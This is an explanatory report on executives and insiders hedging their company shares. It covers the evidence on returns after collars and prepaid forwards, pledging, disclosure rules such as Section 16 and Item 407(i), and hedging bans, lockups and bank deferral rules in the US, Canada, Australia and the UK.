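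For forwards, the 9-point shortfall against peers with insider sales is very unlikely to be chance. But the shares still rose 5 percent on average, roughly in line with the market, so the typical user would have made a little money without hedging. The swap figures are nearly useless because they range from −29 to +11 percent and come from at most 33 people.

Insiders who used exchange funds did not seem to be hedging ahead of bad news. A fund can take months to assemble, which makes the hedge hard to time, and the bank that runs it has a reason to reject shares it distrusts. In the published version of the study, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?*, Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2015) conclude that exchange funds served mainly for diversification and that forwards and collars fit strategic timing better.

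Earlier studies give this conclusion mixed support. The 2001 study found no significant fall after collars. Jagolinzer and colleagues found that both share prices and earnings deteriorated after forwards. They argue that neither the market's reaction to the disclosure, the kind of person who hedges, nor a general tendency of prices to reverse explains the pattern. Bettis and colleagues describe those results more cautiously because the returns were not statistically different from zero on most benchmarks. Posner's *New research suggests possible opportunistic use of prepaid variable forward contracts* summarises a 2009 newspaper report of an 8 percent shortfall after forwards. That report appears to draw on the same data as the 2009 draft and so adds no independent support.

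### Inside information or less care

Shares could fall after a hedge because the insider knew of bad news, or because the insider stopped trying. Comparing hedges with insider sales helps to separate these explanations. An insider who sells shares gives up at least as much exposure as one who puts a collar on the same number of shares. If lack of effort explained the falls, companies with large insider sales should have done at least as badly as companies with hedges. But they did 8 or 9 points better. Private information can explain this if insiders with worse news prefer hedges, which attract less attention than sales.

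Most hedgers also had little power to damage a company by slacking. Nearly three-quarters of those who used collars or forwards were neither chief executive nor chairman, and on average they left about 70 percent of their holdings unhedged. Weakening a finance chief's or an outside director's incentives by that much seems very unlikely to cost a company a tenth of its value within a year.

Lawsuits and accounting corrections give weaker evidence. In the year after a collar, shareholders sued 17 percent of the companies, compared with 4 percent of peers of similar size and industry. About 6 percent corrected their published earnings, compared with 2.5 percent of peers. A correction covers a past period, so some of the problems probably existed before the insider hedged.

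But within two years, shareholders had also sued 20 percent of the companies whose insiders used exchange funds, the same proportion as after forwards and twice the rate among their peers. If exchange funds are innocent diversification, a high rate of lawsuits is not enough to show that insiders had inside information. Share prices had risen sharply in both groups, and both made far more acquisitions than their peers, which may be reason enough for shareholders to sue when prices fall.

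When a company's share price falls after an executive hedges, the fall may prove little about how carefully the executive ran the company. Maurice Greenberg stepped down as chief executive of the insurer AIG in 2005, after an accounting scandal. That year he used a prepaid forward to hedge 4.42 million shares, which were trading at around $67. By the time he settled the contract in 2008, the price was $1.97, and he had made more than $230 million. Bettis and colleagues cite this as an example of possible opportunism. But Greenberg had already left the job when he hedged, so the hedge could not have made him run AIG less carefully, and he probably did not foresee a collapse three years away.

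A stake is still less reliable if insiders hedge when they learn of a danger, because their exposure then shrinks just as the shares become likely to lose value. An executive who expects to be able to hedge also has less reason to prevent the danger, even before hedging any shares. Researchers cannot detect this effect from share prices after a hedge, because it would also be present at companies whose executives could have hedged but never needed to.

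Executives choose whether to hedge, which makes comparisons between hedged and unhedged companies hard to interpret. Bettis and colleagues found fewer independent directors at companies where insiders hedged. They estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of outside directors on a board is associated with about 27 percent lower odds of hedging by insiders. A weak board might permit hedging and also overlook bad accounting or a foolish acquisition, in which case the company would have suffered even if the insider had not hedged.

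### Whether hedging changed how companies were run

The studies of reported hedges measure share prices, earnings and lawsuits, rather than how much care executives took. Later work has a similar focus, such as Gagnon and Philippot's *Are Incentive Contract Settlements Nonevents?* (2020), which examined returns and volatility when insiders signed and settled forwards. A convincing study of hedging and care would measure what executives did, for example how much they spent on maintenance or how many accidents their companies had. It would also need an outside event that made hedging easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

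The closest we have to evidence of how executives behaved is Gao's comparison of executives by how much hedging would cost them. As predicted, boards tied pay more closely to performance where hedging was cheaper. These boards also made pay more sensitive to share price volatility, and their companies borrowed more.

Executives who can hedge cheaply also behave somewhat differently. They keep more options that they could already exercise at a profit and pursue fewer diversifying projects. The second finding fits the earlier argument that hedging makes managers less timid.

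These results suggest that executives' ability to hedge affects companies, but they do not show that any particular hedge did. Hedging tends to be easier at large companies, which differ from small ones in many other ways. The results also concern risk-taking in business strategy, and a company that diversifies less is not necessarily less careful about accidents. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a hedged AI executive would cut short a safety test.

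### Borrowing against shares

Recent research has focused more on pledging, in which an executive uses shares as collateral for a loan. *Why do U.S. CEOs pledge their own company's stock?* (Fabisik, 2019) covers American chief executives from 2007 to 2016. At 7.6 percent of listed companies, the chief executive pledged shares at some point, and those who did pledged 38 percent of their holding on average. The average loan was $65 million, but the median was $4.9 million.

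Few of the executives who pledged shares were hedging. Counting each year at each company separately, executives wanted cash without giving up their shares in 90.5 percent of cases. In 6 percent they borrowed to buy more of the company's stock, and in only 3.5 percent was the pledge part of a hedge such as a prepaid forward. A co-founder of the lending platform Blend, for example, borrowed against his stake mostly to buy extra shares before the company listed, according to Fortune (2024). This increased his net exposure, so a pledge does not always mean that the holder has reduced their risk.

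Pledging could still affect how executives run a company, because an executive who fears a margin call might avoid risky projects. Fabisik looked for this during industry downturns, when margin calls are more likely, and found no change in research spending, capital investment or diversification. The test included only executives who had borrowed for cash, so it does not show how hedging affects these decisions. Opposite effects may also have cancelled out, because executives who spread the borrowed money across other investments could bear more risk in the company, while those who spent it could not.

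Masulis and Dou, in *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral*, found less risk-taking at companies with pledged shares. They studied Taiwan, where a change in regulation reduced pledging. That change gave them better evidence than a simple comparison of pledgers with other executives, at least for their main finding that pledging made shareholders poorer. They also found that margin calls worsened crashes. Pan and Qian (2024), in *Firm financing through insider stock pledges*, suspect that such results reflect conditions in particular markets, and looked for a different pattern in mainland China.

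Even if the Taiwanese result holds elsewhere, it does not apply to hedging, because a margin call makes a fall in the share price more painful for the borrower, whereas a hedge makes it less painful. If anything, the result suggests that executives respond to their personal exposure, which is the assumption behind the case against hedging.

Heavy pledging can also hurt other shareholders when prices fall. Fabisik found that between May and October 2008, returns were 2.9 percentage points lower when the fraction of shares pledged was 13.9 points higher. In October 2012 Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, proposed opposing all pledging. Shares in companies with pledging chief executives then did 0.1 to 0.4 percent worse than others. A month later the firm said it would oppose only large pledges, and companies whose chief executives had pledged more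 than 1 percent of all shares did 0.5 to 1 percent better than companies without pledging. Investors apparently prefer a chief executive who borrows a little against shares to one who sells them, as long as a margin call would not force the sale of a large block of stock.

### How rare hedging is

In 2000, the busiest year for hedging in the 2009 draft, insiders reported hedges at no more than 163 companies, or a little over 2 percent of the roughly 7,000 then listed in the United States. About 217 people hedged that year. If each listed company had only ten insiders who had to report, that is about 0.3 percent of insiders.

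Reported hedging fell after 2000 and later recovered. Dye and Sridhar cite a press count of 48 companies with reported hedging in 2007 and 107 in 2009. Even the larger count would be under 3 percent of listed companies. Fabisik's figures imply that chief executives used pledged shares for a hedge in fewer than 3 of every thousand company-years between 2007 and 2016. This rate excludes hedges without a pledge and hedges by anyone below the chief executive.

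These counts are minimums, and they depend heavily on how researchers searched. For 1996 to 2002, Jagolinzer and colleagues found 74 forwards by searching electronic filings for keywords. Bettis and colleagues found 444 for the same years, mainly because the company that supplied their data had gone through the paper filings by hand. Bisin and colleagues quote a count of 31 hedges for 2000, while the 2009 draft lists 322 for that year, or 184 without exchange funds.

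Even a hedge that an insider reports can escape notice for years. In September 2000 Bernie Ebbers, the chief executive of the telecommunications company WorldCom, agreed to deliver 3 million shares in April 2002 and received $70 million in advance. He reported the contract in October 2000. Yet in July 2002, after the company's accounting fraud had come to light, the New York Times wrote that Ebbers had not sold any shares since 1996. *Insider Trading by Other Means* (Avci, Schipani and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to introduce a wider problem. It finds that since 1992 insiders have reported more than $1.5 trillion of transactions under a catch-all category for "other" trades, which prosecutors, journalists and researchers rarely examine. Trades that fit the suspicious patterns the paper describes beat the market by up to 20 percent on average.

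Insiders with bad news have the most to gain from reporting their hedges obscurely, so hedging may be more common and better timed than the known cases suggest. Staff below the senior ranks do not have to report their hedges, and these studies contain no evidence about how often they hedge.

In theory, executives should often find secret hedging irresistible, but recorded hedging is less common than that would suggest. Under-reporting could explain part of the gap, and optimism may explain some of the rest. Among the chief executives who pledged shares, borrowing to buy more stock was nearly twice as common as hedging. Others may sell their shares instead, which requires no bank or complicated contract.

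People with large stakes in fast-rising companies probably hedge at higher rates than these averages. Bettis and colleagues found that hedges were more likely where insiders owned more of the company. In the 2009 draft, companies that had listed within the past two years had about 3.6 times the odds of an insider hedge, compared with similar companies in a corporate governance database. A comparison with a broader set of companies showed no clear difference for new listings, but in both comparisons hedges were more likely after a recent rise in the share price.

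## Disclosure rules for insiders' hedges

Most of what researchers know about insiders' hedges comes from reports that American law requires. Directors, senior officers and large shareholders of listed companies must report each hedge of the company's shares within two business days. Companies must publish their hedging policies, but they don't have to list their staff's hedges. The public therefore rarely learns of an ordinary employee's hedge, or of a director's bet against an index or a rival.

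| Rule | Who discloses | What becomes public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 16(a), United States | Directors, officers and holders of more than 10% | Trades in the company's shares and in derivatives on them | Usually within two business days |
| Item 403(b), United States | The company | Shares that directors and top executives have pledged | Yearly |
| Item 407(i), United States | The company | Its policy on hedging by staff and directors | Before shareholders elect directors |
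| Item 408(b), United States | The company | Its insider trading policy | Yearly |
| National Instrument 55-104, Canada | Directors, top executives and large holders | Trades, derivatives and other deals that change their exposure | Within five days |

### How insiders report a hedge

Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to a company's directors and officers and to anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a class of its registered shares. They must report their trades in the company's shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a public form, Form 4. They must also report trades in derivatives on those shares, including collars, since a collar consists of two options. The SEC confirmed in 2003 that the rule also covers prepaid forwards.

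Swaps caused more confusion, because each is a private contract with its own terms and the shares may never change hands. The SEC addressed them in a proposal in the Federal Register (1994). In its example, an insider agrees to pay a bank any gain on 100,000 shares over three years, and the bank agrees to pay the insider for any loss. The insider keeps the shares and the votes. The SEC reasoned that this locks in the value of the shares as fully as a sale would. It therefore wanted the insider to report selling a right to the gains and buying a right to compensation for losses.

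The final rules, in the Federal Register (1996), let insiders choose how to describe a swap as long as they gave certain facts, including the date, the term, the number of shares, the price locked in and the insider's total holding afterwards. The SEC also gave swaps and similar contracts their own code, K.

Insiders once had until ten days after the end of the month to report a hedge, so someone who hedged on 1 March could wait until 10 April. In 2002, Congress shortened the limit to two business days.

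Even a prompt and complete report doesn't give the insider's net exposure. Suppose the founder from the earlier examples puts the three-month collar from $90 to $115 on all one million shares. The founder would report both options, their prices and their expiry date, and would still appear as the owner of one million shares. In the Black–Scholes model, the founder's exposure would initially equal that of someone with about 460,000 unhedged shares, and it would shrink to almost nothing if the price fell far below $90. A reader would have to calculate this exposure and update it as the price moved. Hu and Black (2007) make the same observation about an executive whose collar runs from $45 to $60 in *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership*.

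### What companies must publish

Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law Congress passed in 2010, required the SEC to make companies disclose whether their employees and directors may hedge. A Senate committee wanted shareholders to know if executives could use hedges to avoid requirements to hold stock for the long term. The SEC proposed a rule in 2015 and adopted it as Item 407(i) in December 2018. It took effect for larger companies in fiscal years starting from July 2019, and for smaller and recently listed ones a year later.

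The SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* explains that Item 407(i) requires a company to summarise its hedging policy or publish it in full in the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they elect directors. A summary must name the groups of people the policy covers and any kinds of hedge it specifically allows or forbids. A company with no policy must say so or state that it generally permits hedging. Item 407(i) doesn't ban any hedge or require anyone to report one.

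The rule leaves "hedge" undefined, so each company decides what its policy covers. Some commenters on the proposal feared that a fixed definition would invite evasion and soon go out of date. But without one, two companies can both announce a ban on hedging and mean different things. A company that bans hedging by executives also doesn't have to say that everyone else may hedge, so a reader has to notice that the policy doesn't mention them.

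A company's hedging policy makes its directors' trade reports easier to interpret. If a director reports a collar at a company that bans collars, the director has probably broken the policy or obtained an exception. If the company has no policy, the collar is allowed. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because the directors may not have hedged or may have hedged without reporting it.

The SEC considered making companies list actual hedges in their proxy statements. It decided that this would largely repeat what officers and directors already report, and that collecting the same information from other employees would cost too much.

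Item 408(b), adopted in 2022, also requires companies to say whether they have an insider trading policy and, if not, to explain why. Companies that have one file it with their annual report. These policies often contain the company's hedging rules, and the full text may include details that a summary omits, such as whether staff can buy options on a rival's shares. Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure* reports that Uyeda has suggested deleting the requirement to say whether a policy exists.

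### Canada's broader test

Canada's National Instrument 55-104, adopted in 2010, relies less on the type of contract. Directors, top executives and large shareholders must report trades, derivatives and any other arrangement that changes their economic exposure to the company. A 2004 Canadian rule had already targeted "equity monetization", in which an insider gets cash for shares without formally selling them.

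One advantage of this test is how it treats loans. An insider who borrows against shares doesn't have to report the loan if the lender can pursue the insider's other assets. The exemption doesn't apply if the lender can claim only the shares, because only that kind of loan works as a hedge. The SEC also recognises that such a loan can be a hedge, but it does so in the rule on company policies, which doesn't require the borrower to report anything.

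A broad test is harder to evade by inventing a new contract, but harder to apply, because insiders and their lawyers have to judge whether an unusual arrangement changes the insiders' exposure. Canadian companies must also disclose each year whether their directors and top executives are allowed to hedge.

Hong Kong broadened its disclosure rules in 2003. Hu and Black say it did so because controlling shareholders were using swaps to shed economic ownership while keeping their shares.

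### Positions that go unreported

Company law generally gives shareholders votes in proportion to what they own, partly because people who will bear the losses have a reason to vote well. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, argue that derivatives now let insiders and outside investors easily separate votes from economic ownership. In their terms, Section 16 covers most of an insider's net economic ownership but misses most related assets, such as shares in another company, which are also part of the insider's overall economic interest.

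The 1994 and 1996 releases specifically exclude swaps on a broad, publicly traded index from reporting. An insider may have to report a swap on a narrow index that contains the company's shares, but does not have to report a short position in a rival. A founder could therefore short enough of a broad index to lose nothing in an industry-wide accident and still file the same Form 4 reports as someone with $50 million at risk.

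A practical reason for leaving these assets out is that something in a large portfolio will usually rise when the insider's company falls. Lawyers who commented on Item 407(i) pointed out that buying shares in an unrelated company could count as a hedge if the two prices tended to move in opposite directions. A rule aimed at safety would have to pick out only the positions that pay out after an accident.

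Trusts are another gap in disclosure. Before 1996, many family trusts had to file their own reports if an insider was the trustee. The SEC dropped this requirement for trusts with 10 percent or less of the shares because the insiders were already reporting most of the same trades. An insider who benefits from a trust and controls its investments still has to report. But if a founder's shares are in a trust with an independent trustee, the trustee can generally put a collar on them without anyone having to report it publicly. The founder may have little personal stake in those shares by then, although outsiders may still think of them as the founder's.

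### People the rules don't reach

Ordinary employees don't have to report hedges. In the debate over Item 407(i), several commenters said that people below executive level don't make the decisions that affect a company's share price. The SEC agreed about most of these people but named exceptions, including "key research scientists and founding employees". The final rule covers companies' hedging policies for these employees, but their trades stay private.

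Section 16 and Item 407(i) don't apply to companies that haven't registered their shares with the SEC, so investors in those companies can learn about hedges only by asking or by requiring disclosure by contract. When a company lists, its insiders must file an initial statement of their holdings, including derivatives, but the statement won't include a collar that has already expired.

Former directors and officers mostly stop reporting their trades too. Under a change that the SEC proposed in 1994 and later adopted, they have to report a trade only if it comes within six months of an opposite trade they made while in office. An executive could therefore approve a risky product, resign and hedge without telling the public.

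Large outside investors can avoid insider status by staying below the 10 percent ownership threshold. Perry, the hedge fund that wanted Mylan to overpay for King, bought 9.9 percent of Mylan. Other American rules apply to such investors but require less disclosure. If a fund manager owns one million shares and has shorted 500,000, the manager reports owning one million on the quarterly form for institutions.

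Hu and Black propose replacing five sets of American ownership disclosure rules with one. Large investors would report economic as well as voting ownership, short positions as well as long ones, and any shares they had lent or borrowed. The need may have grown since then, as Hu and Hamermesh (2024) find in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments* that the separation of votes from economic interest is increasingly common among institutional investors. The proposal would change much less for executives, because Section 16 already covers most contracts on their company's shares.

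### Whether disclosure has worked

Disclosure can work only if insiders report their hedges and readers find the reports. Investors might then pay less for the shares, and insiders might hedge less to avoid the attention.

Insiders seem to have become more prompt in reporting their trades. In 1990 they reported about 21 percent of market trades more than three days late, according to the Federal Register. Between May 1991 and March 1994, after a new rule made companies name late filers, about 5 percent were that late. The rule probably helped, though the comparison has no control group. The figures also cover all market trades, of which hedges were a tiny part, and they don't count an insider who never files as late.

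Finding the reports has been harder. The SEC let insiders describe swaps in their own way, so readers couldn't rely on standard wording, and insiders often put the terms of a hedge in footnotes. This helps explain why researchers who searched in different ways counted such different numbers of forwards. Even in 2018, the SEC noted that investors might have to combine several forms and decide for themselves whether a transaction was a hedge.

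The evidence on prices is indirect. If Jagolinzer and colleagues are right that the market's reaction to disclosure doesn't explain the poor returns after insiders' forwards, investors learned less from the reports than the insiders knew. A better test would compare share prices in the days after clear reports with those after obscure ones. If prices fell promptly only after the clear reports, clearer disclosure would probably make hedging less profitable for insiders with bad news.

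It is unclear whether disclosure has made insiders hedge less. The number of companies with reported hedges more than doubled between 2007 and 2009, when the two-day deadline was already in force. But the financial crisis gave insiders an unusually strong reason to hedge, so the increase doesn't show that disclosure failed.

The SEC randomly sampled 100 companies from each of four groups and checked their 2017 proxy statements for hedging policies. Nearly all the policies it found banned or restricted hedging.

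| Companies | Policy for top executives | Policy for directors | Policy for other employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 97% | 77% | 51% |
| S&P SmallCap 600 | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| Other emerging growth companies | 15% | 13% | 11% |

In 2012, only 67 percent of S&P 500 companies and 29 percent of a sample from the SmallCap 600 had disclosed a policy for top executives. The increases are much too large to be sampling error, but they came before Item 407(i) took effect. Companies may have acted because they expected the rule or because shareholders and their advisers pressed them. Some may already have had a policy and just started disclosing it. The SEC couldn't separate these causes.

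Larger companies had to disclose their hedging policies a year before smaller ones did, so researchers could compare how hedging changed in each group. But the pandemic disrupted the stock market during that year, and hedges are rare. The SEC estimated that about 3,140 companies qualified for the later date. If insiders at 2 percent of them, or about 63 companies, normally reported a hedge each year, a drop of a quarter would mean about 16 fewer companies. Normal variation from year to year could easily hide that drop.

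### The case for less disclosure

Companies complain that American rules on pay disclosure take too much work and give investors little of value. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, has said that the main pay rule, Item 402, "epitomizes the problems with the SEC's disclosure rules overall", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*. But the SEC estimated that the paperwork for Item 407(i) would take a company only two hours in the first year and one hour a year after that.

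The indirect costs could be larger. Some lawyers warned that small companies would feel obliged to ban hedging rather than admit they had no policy. Executives at these companies often have most of their wealth in the company, and without hedges they might avoid worthwhile risks or hold fewer shares. The benefits are also uncertain. The SEC cites the 2015 study by Bettis and colleagues, which found no significant link between insiders' hedges and changes in investment, earnings management or company risk.

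Disclosure could also encourage hedging by making it look normal. That seems unlikely among the largest companies, where an admission that executives may hedge would stand out. It is more plausible among small companies. If the 2017 pattern had continued, more than 90 percent of smaller reporting companies would have had to disclose that they had no hedging policy for their executives. A director who read a dozen such statements might reasonably conclude that hedging was acceptable.

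On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed requiring most companies to report pay for two executives instead of five, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Companies would still have to publish their hedging and insider trading policies, because the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Items 407 and 408 among the rules to be amended. The proposal would amend Item 403, which covers pledged shares. If the SEC applied its narrower definition of top executives there, the proxy statement might no longer list a forward by a company's third most senior executive individually as a pledge. The executive would still have to report the forward on Form 4.

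An earlier proposal, from May 2026, would exempt about 81 percent of public companies from holding advisory votes on executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). Shareholders at those companies who disliked the hedging policy would lose one way to object, though they could still vote against directors.

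Neither proposal has changed the current requirements. If the SEC adopts the November proposal in 2027, companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will first have to follow it in their 2029 proxy statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

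## Hedging bans, lockups, holding periods and clawbacks

Disclosure rules let insiders hedge as long as they report it. Other rules forbid hedging, delay the sale of shares, or make executives return pay. Each rule covers only some people, some kinds of pay or some contracts, so an executive who wants to reduce risk can often do so legally.

| Restriction | What it forbids | Who polices it | Penalty | Main way round |
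|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 16(c), United States | Short sales of the company's shares by directors, officers and large holders | SEC | The SEC's general sanctions | Puts on shares already owned |
| Section 206J, Australia | Hedges of unvested or locked pay by top executives and their relatives | Australia's securities regulator | A small fine | Hedging vested shares |
| Bank pay rules, UK and EU | Personal hedges and insurance that undermine pay at risk | The bank, under its supervisor | Sanctions on the bank, discipline for the employee | Positions the bank can't see |
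| Company policy | Whatever the board chooses | Usually the company's lawyers | Discipline or dismissal | A waiver, or a hedge the policy omits |
| Lockup | Sales, pledges and hedges, usually for 180 days | Underwriters and the company | A claim for breach of contract | Early release |
| Holding period | Sales before a set date | The employer | Depends on the contract | A hedge, unless another rule bans it |
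| Rule 10D-1, United States | Keeping bonuses that rested on wrong accounts | The company and its stock exchange | Delisting of the company | Pay that doesn't depend on financial results |

### The American ban on short sales

According to the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, Section 16(c) of the Securities Exchange Act bars insiders who must report their trades under Section 16(a) from selling shares of their company that they don't own. If they do own the shares, they must deliver them within 20 days of the sale. The delivery requirement stops insiders from keeping their own shares while they borrow and sell someone else's. The founder in the first example, who kept $100 million of stock and shorted $60 million, would therefore break the law if the company were listed in the United States.

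The founder could legally get similar protection from puts. An SEC rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Derivative securities*, exempts positions that gain when the shares fall from Section 16(c), as long as they cover no more shares than the insider otherwise owns. If the founder owns one million shares, they may buy puts on one million but not on 1.2 million. Section 16(c) therefore stops insiders from using their own company's shares to profit overall from a fall, but it doesn't make them bear a loss.

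The ban also does not cover other companies' shares. The CFA Institute lists sector-specific inverse exchange-traded funds, which rise when an industry's shares fall, among the instruments executives can use to hedge. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy these funds, and a founder who bought enough could profit from an accident that hurt the whole industry.

Courts were reading the ban on short sales narrowly long before the SEC wrote the exemption for puts. In a case recorded by Justia, a director of the trailer maker Fruehauf had sold calls on 1,000 of its shares and puts on 500. The plaintiff argued that the calls were illegal short sales, but a federal judge dismissed the claim in 1961.

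Under Section 16(b), a company or its shareholders can sue to recover an insider's profit from buying and selling within six months. Section 16(c) has no such provision, so enforcement falls mainly to the SEC. The SEC pursues insiders who report their trades late. In one group of cases, involving more than $90 million of transactions, its staff used data analytics to find repeat offenders. Cases about short sales are much harder to find, perhaps because insiders obey the ban or because they have little reason to break it when puts are legal.

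### Why Schizer thought the barriers fragile

In 2000, Schizer found that American law prevented executives from hedging the options in their pay, at least for the time being, but left them relatively free to hedge the shares. Few contracts limited hedging. Securities law blocked the simplest option hedges by the most senior executives, and tax law blocked the rest, including all option hedges by less senior staff.

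The exemption for puts helps to explain why executives could hedge shares more easily than options. An executive who has options on a million shares but owns no shares can't use it. The tax obstacle is that a gain from exercising options normally counts as ordinary income, while a loss on the hedge is normally a capital loss, which the executive can deduct only against capital gains, apart from a small amount. An executive with no capital gains who made $10 million by exercising options while losing $10 million on a hedge would break even before tax and still owe tax on nearly $10 million.

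Schizer considered this arrangement unstable because nobody had designed the tax rules to keep executives exposed to their company's shares. Congress could fix the mismatch to make the rules fairer and accidentally open the way to hedging. The rules also blocked some harmless hedges and missed some harmful ones, and investment bankers were looking for ways around them. Schizer wanted lawmakers and companies to replace them with better limits in securities law and in contracts.

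After Congress taxed swaps as sales in 1997, insiders turned to collars and later more often to prepaid forwards, which supports the argument. Large companies have since adopted many of the contractual limits that Schizer recommended, but securities law still lets insiders hedge shares they own. Contractual limits can also fail, because a board that bans hedging can usually waive the ban for a founder it doesn't want to upset.

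### Australia's ban on hedging unpaid remuneration

Australia made some executive hedging a crime through the *Corporations Amendment (Improving Accountability on Director and Executive Remuneration) Act 2011*, which added section 206J to the country's company law. The section covers directors and senior managers of companies that must make regular public disclosures, including listed companies. They may not enter any arrangement that limits their exposure to risk on pay that has not vested, or that has vested but is still under a holding lock.

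The ban also covers spouses, children, dependants, companies the executive controls, and other relatives who might influence the executive's dealings. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive who hedged meant to break the law. A relative who hedges intentionally commits an offence, and so does an executive who is reckless about the relative's hedge.

Section 206J bans arrangements based on their effect, so it could cover a short position in an index as well as a collar. But regulators would have to show that the position limited the executive's risk, which would be difficult for a broad index. The Australian Government's *Corporations Amendment Regulations 2011 (No. 2)* (2011) lists some arrangements that always count as hedges. According to Guerdon Associates' *What is an executive remuneration hedge, and when is it illegal?* (2011), the draft also named two that don't count, which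 were insurance against the executive's own death, illness or incapacity, and protection against currency movements. Both mostly protect the executive from bad luck and leave the penalty for careless management in place.

The maximum penalty for hedging under the 2011 law was 60 penalty units, then worth A$6,600. An executive with A$5 million of unvested shares who bought puts with a floor 10 percent below the current price would save A$2 million if the shares halved. Fear of a conviction and bad publicity probably deters more people than the fine. The same law set a maximum of 200 penalty units and five years in prison for executives who misuse other shareholders' votes on executive pay.

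The ban ends once the pay has vested and any holding lock has expired, so an executive can wait until then and hedge. It doesn't cover a founder's original shares, because they are not pay, so the founder in the example could hedge all one million of them. The wording also doesn't seem to cover executives who have resigned but are still waiting for deferred pay. It is unclear how often the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which enforces the law, has used section 206J.

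### Promises by bank staff

After the 2008 financial crisis, international standards called on banks to stop staff from hedging their bonuses. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* rules require banks to make employees promise not to use personal hedging or insurance to undermine the link between their pay and risk. Banks must also maintain effective arrangements to ensure that employees keep this promise.

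The rule therefore puts the legal duty on the bank, and an employee who hedges answers mainly to the employer. At the largest banks, other parts of the rules void certain pay agreements, such as an improper guaranteed bonus, but they don't void personal hedges, so a dealer who sold one would still have to pay out.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance, *Remuneration* (2025), gives one example of a forbidden hedge, in which somebody agrees to compensate an employee for cuts to their pay. The ban isn't limited to that example, and put options on the bank's shares would presumably count too. Under European guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Prohibitions* (2021), banks should prevent hedging "to the extent possible", for instance through dealing policies and disclosure requirements. Banks can see the trades that employees make through approved brokers, but an account in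 a cousin's name is much harder to find.

### Company bans

American companies began restricting hedging though no general law required it. In 2009, 33 of 90 companies barred insiders from hedging and monetisation deals such as collars and forwards, according to *Survey Results*. Forty-one barred puts and calls, so at least eight prohibited ordinary options but not the tailored contracts that provide the same protection. Eleven discouraged hedging deals but allowed them.

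A survey the next year by Stanford Law School and the magazine Corporate Secretary appeared to find much stricter policies. Governance Intelligence's *Hiding the truth about equity compensation* (2010) reports that only 10 of 135 listed companies allowed prepaid forwards and only seven allowed collars. The wording of the questions probably explains more of the gap between the surveys than the difference in samples does. A company that had never considered forwards would not have banned them, but might not say it allowed them either. Of the 34 companies that permitted some hedging or pledging, 18 required approval first, six did not, and 10 respondents didn't know.

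The SEC's sample showed that by 2017 nearly all S&P 500 companies disclosed limits on hedging by top executives. Fewer banned it completely, because some policies only required approval or forbade particular contracts. Far fewer companies disclosed a hedging policy for other employees, who may include the engineers and researchers best placed to prevent an accident.

Company bans can be broader than Section 16(c). A board could forbid staff to short rivals or AI indices, require them to use approved brokers, and cancel the unvested shares of anyone who breaks these rules. But the company has to discover the breach, and enforcement is awkward if the person who hedged is the founder and controls the board.

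### Lockups after a listing

When a company goes public, the banks that sell its new shares, called underwriters, want to prevent existing holders from selling too many shares at once. They ask directors, executives and nearly all other holders to sign lockup agreements, which usually bar sales for 180 days. Staff who don't sign one are often bound by similar terms in their share plans.

The standard wording in Cooley's *Shares Eligible For Future Sale*, a law firm's drafting guide, restricts more than sales. Holders also may not pledge or lend their shares, buy puts or sell calls on them, or enter any hedge or swap that transfers the "economic consequence of ownership", even in part. This applies whether the contract settles in shares or cash. The wording rules out every hedge described earlier on the founder's own shares, including collars and prepaid forwards. It may not rule out a short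 position in a rival or an AI index, because that position doesn't transfer the consequences of owning these particular shares.

Underwriters can release anyone from a lockup at any time, and some recent technology listings have let holders sell part of their shares before the 180 days were up. Both are compatible with the agreement's purpose, which is to steady the share price rather than to keep anyone careful about the company's products.

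After a lockup ends, SEC Rule 144 still limits sales by directors, executives and others who control the company. In any three months, each may sell up to 1 percent of the outstanding shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is larger. If the founder's company had 50 million shares, the founder could sell at least 500,000 every three months and the whole holding in about half a year.

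### Holding periods that outlast the job

A holding period applies to particular people and can last for years. Some companies require executives to keep shares after the shares vest, or for a time after leaving the company. Holding periods suit slow-moving dangers better than lockups do, but many prohibit only selling the shares, not hedging them. An executive who must keep shares for five years but may hedge them with a collar has very little financial stake in avoiding a disaster.

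British banks have some of the strictest rules on deferred pay, though regulators relaxed them in October 2025. Previously, a bonus could take up to seven years to vest fully, followed by a retention period of six to twelve months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. In *PS21/25* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority reduced the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered and said it no longer expects a retention period for deferred shares. Shares that staff receive immediately still have a one-year retention period.

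Suppose a senior manager receives a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules for the most senior posts, the bank deferred £600,000, which started to vest after three years. Under the new rules, the bank must defer £468,000 (40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest). That amount can vest in equal parts from the first year. The table assumes yearly instalments at the fastest permitted rate.

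| Time since the award | Still unvested, old rules | Still unvested, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Two and a half years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| Three and a half years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Four and a half years | £360,000 | None |

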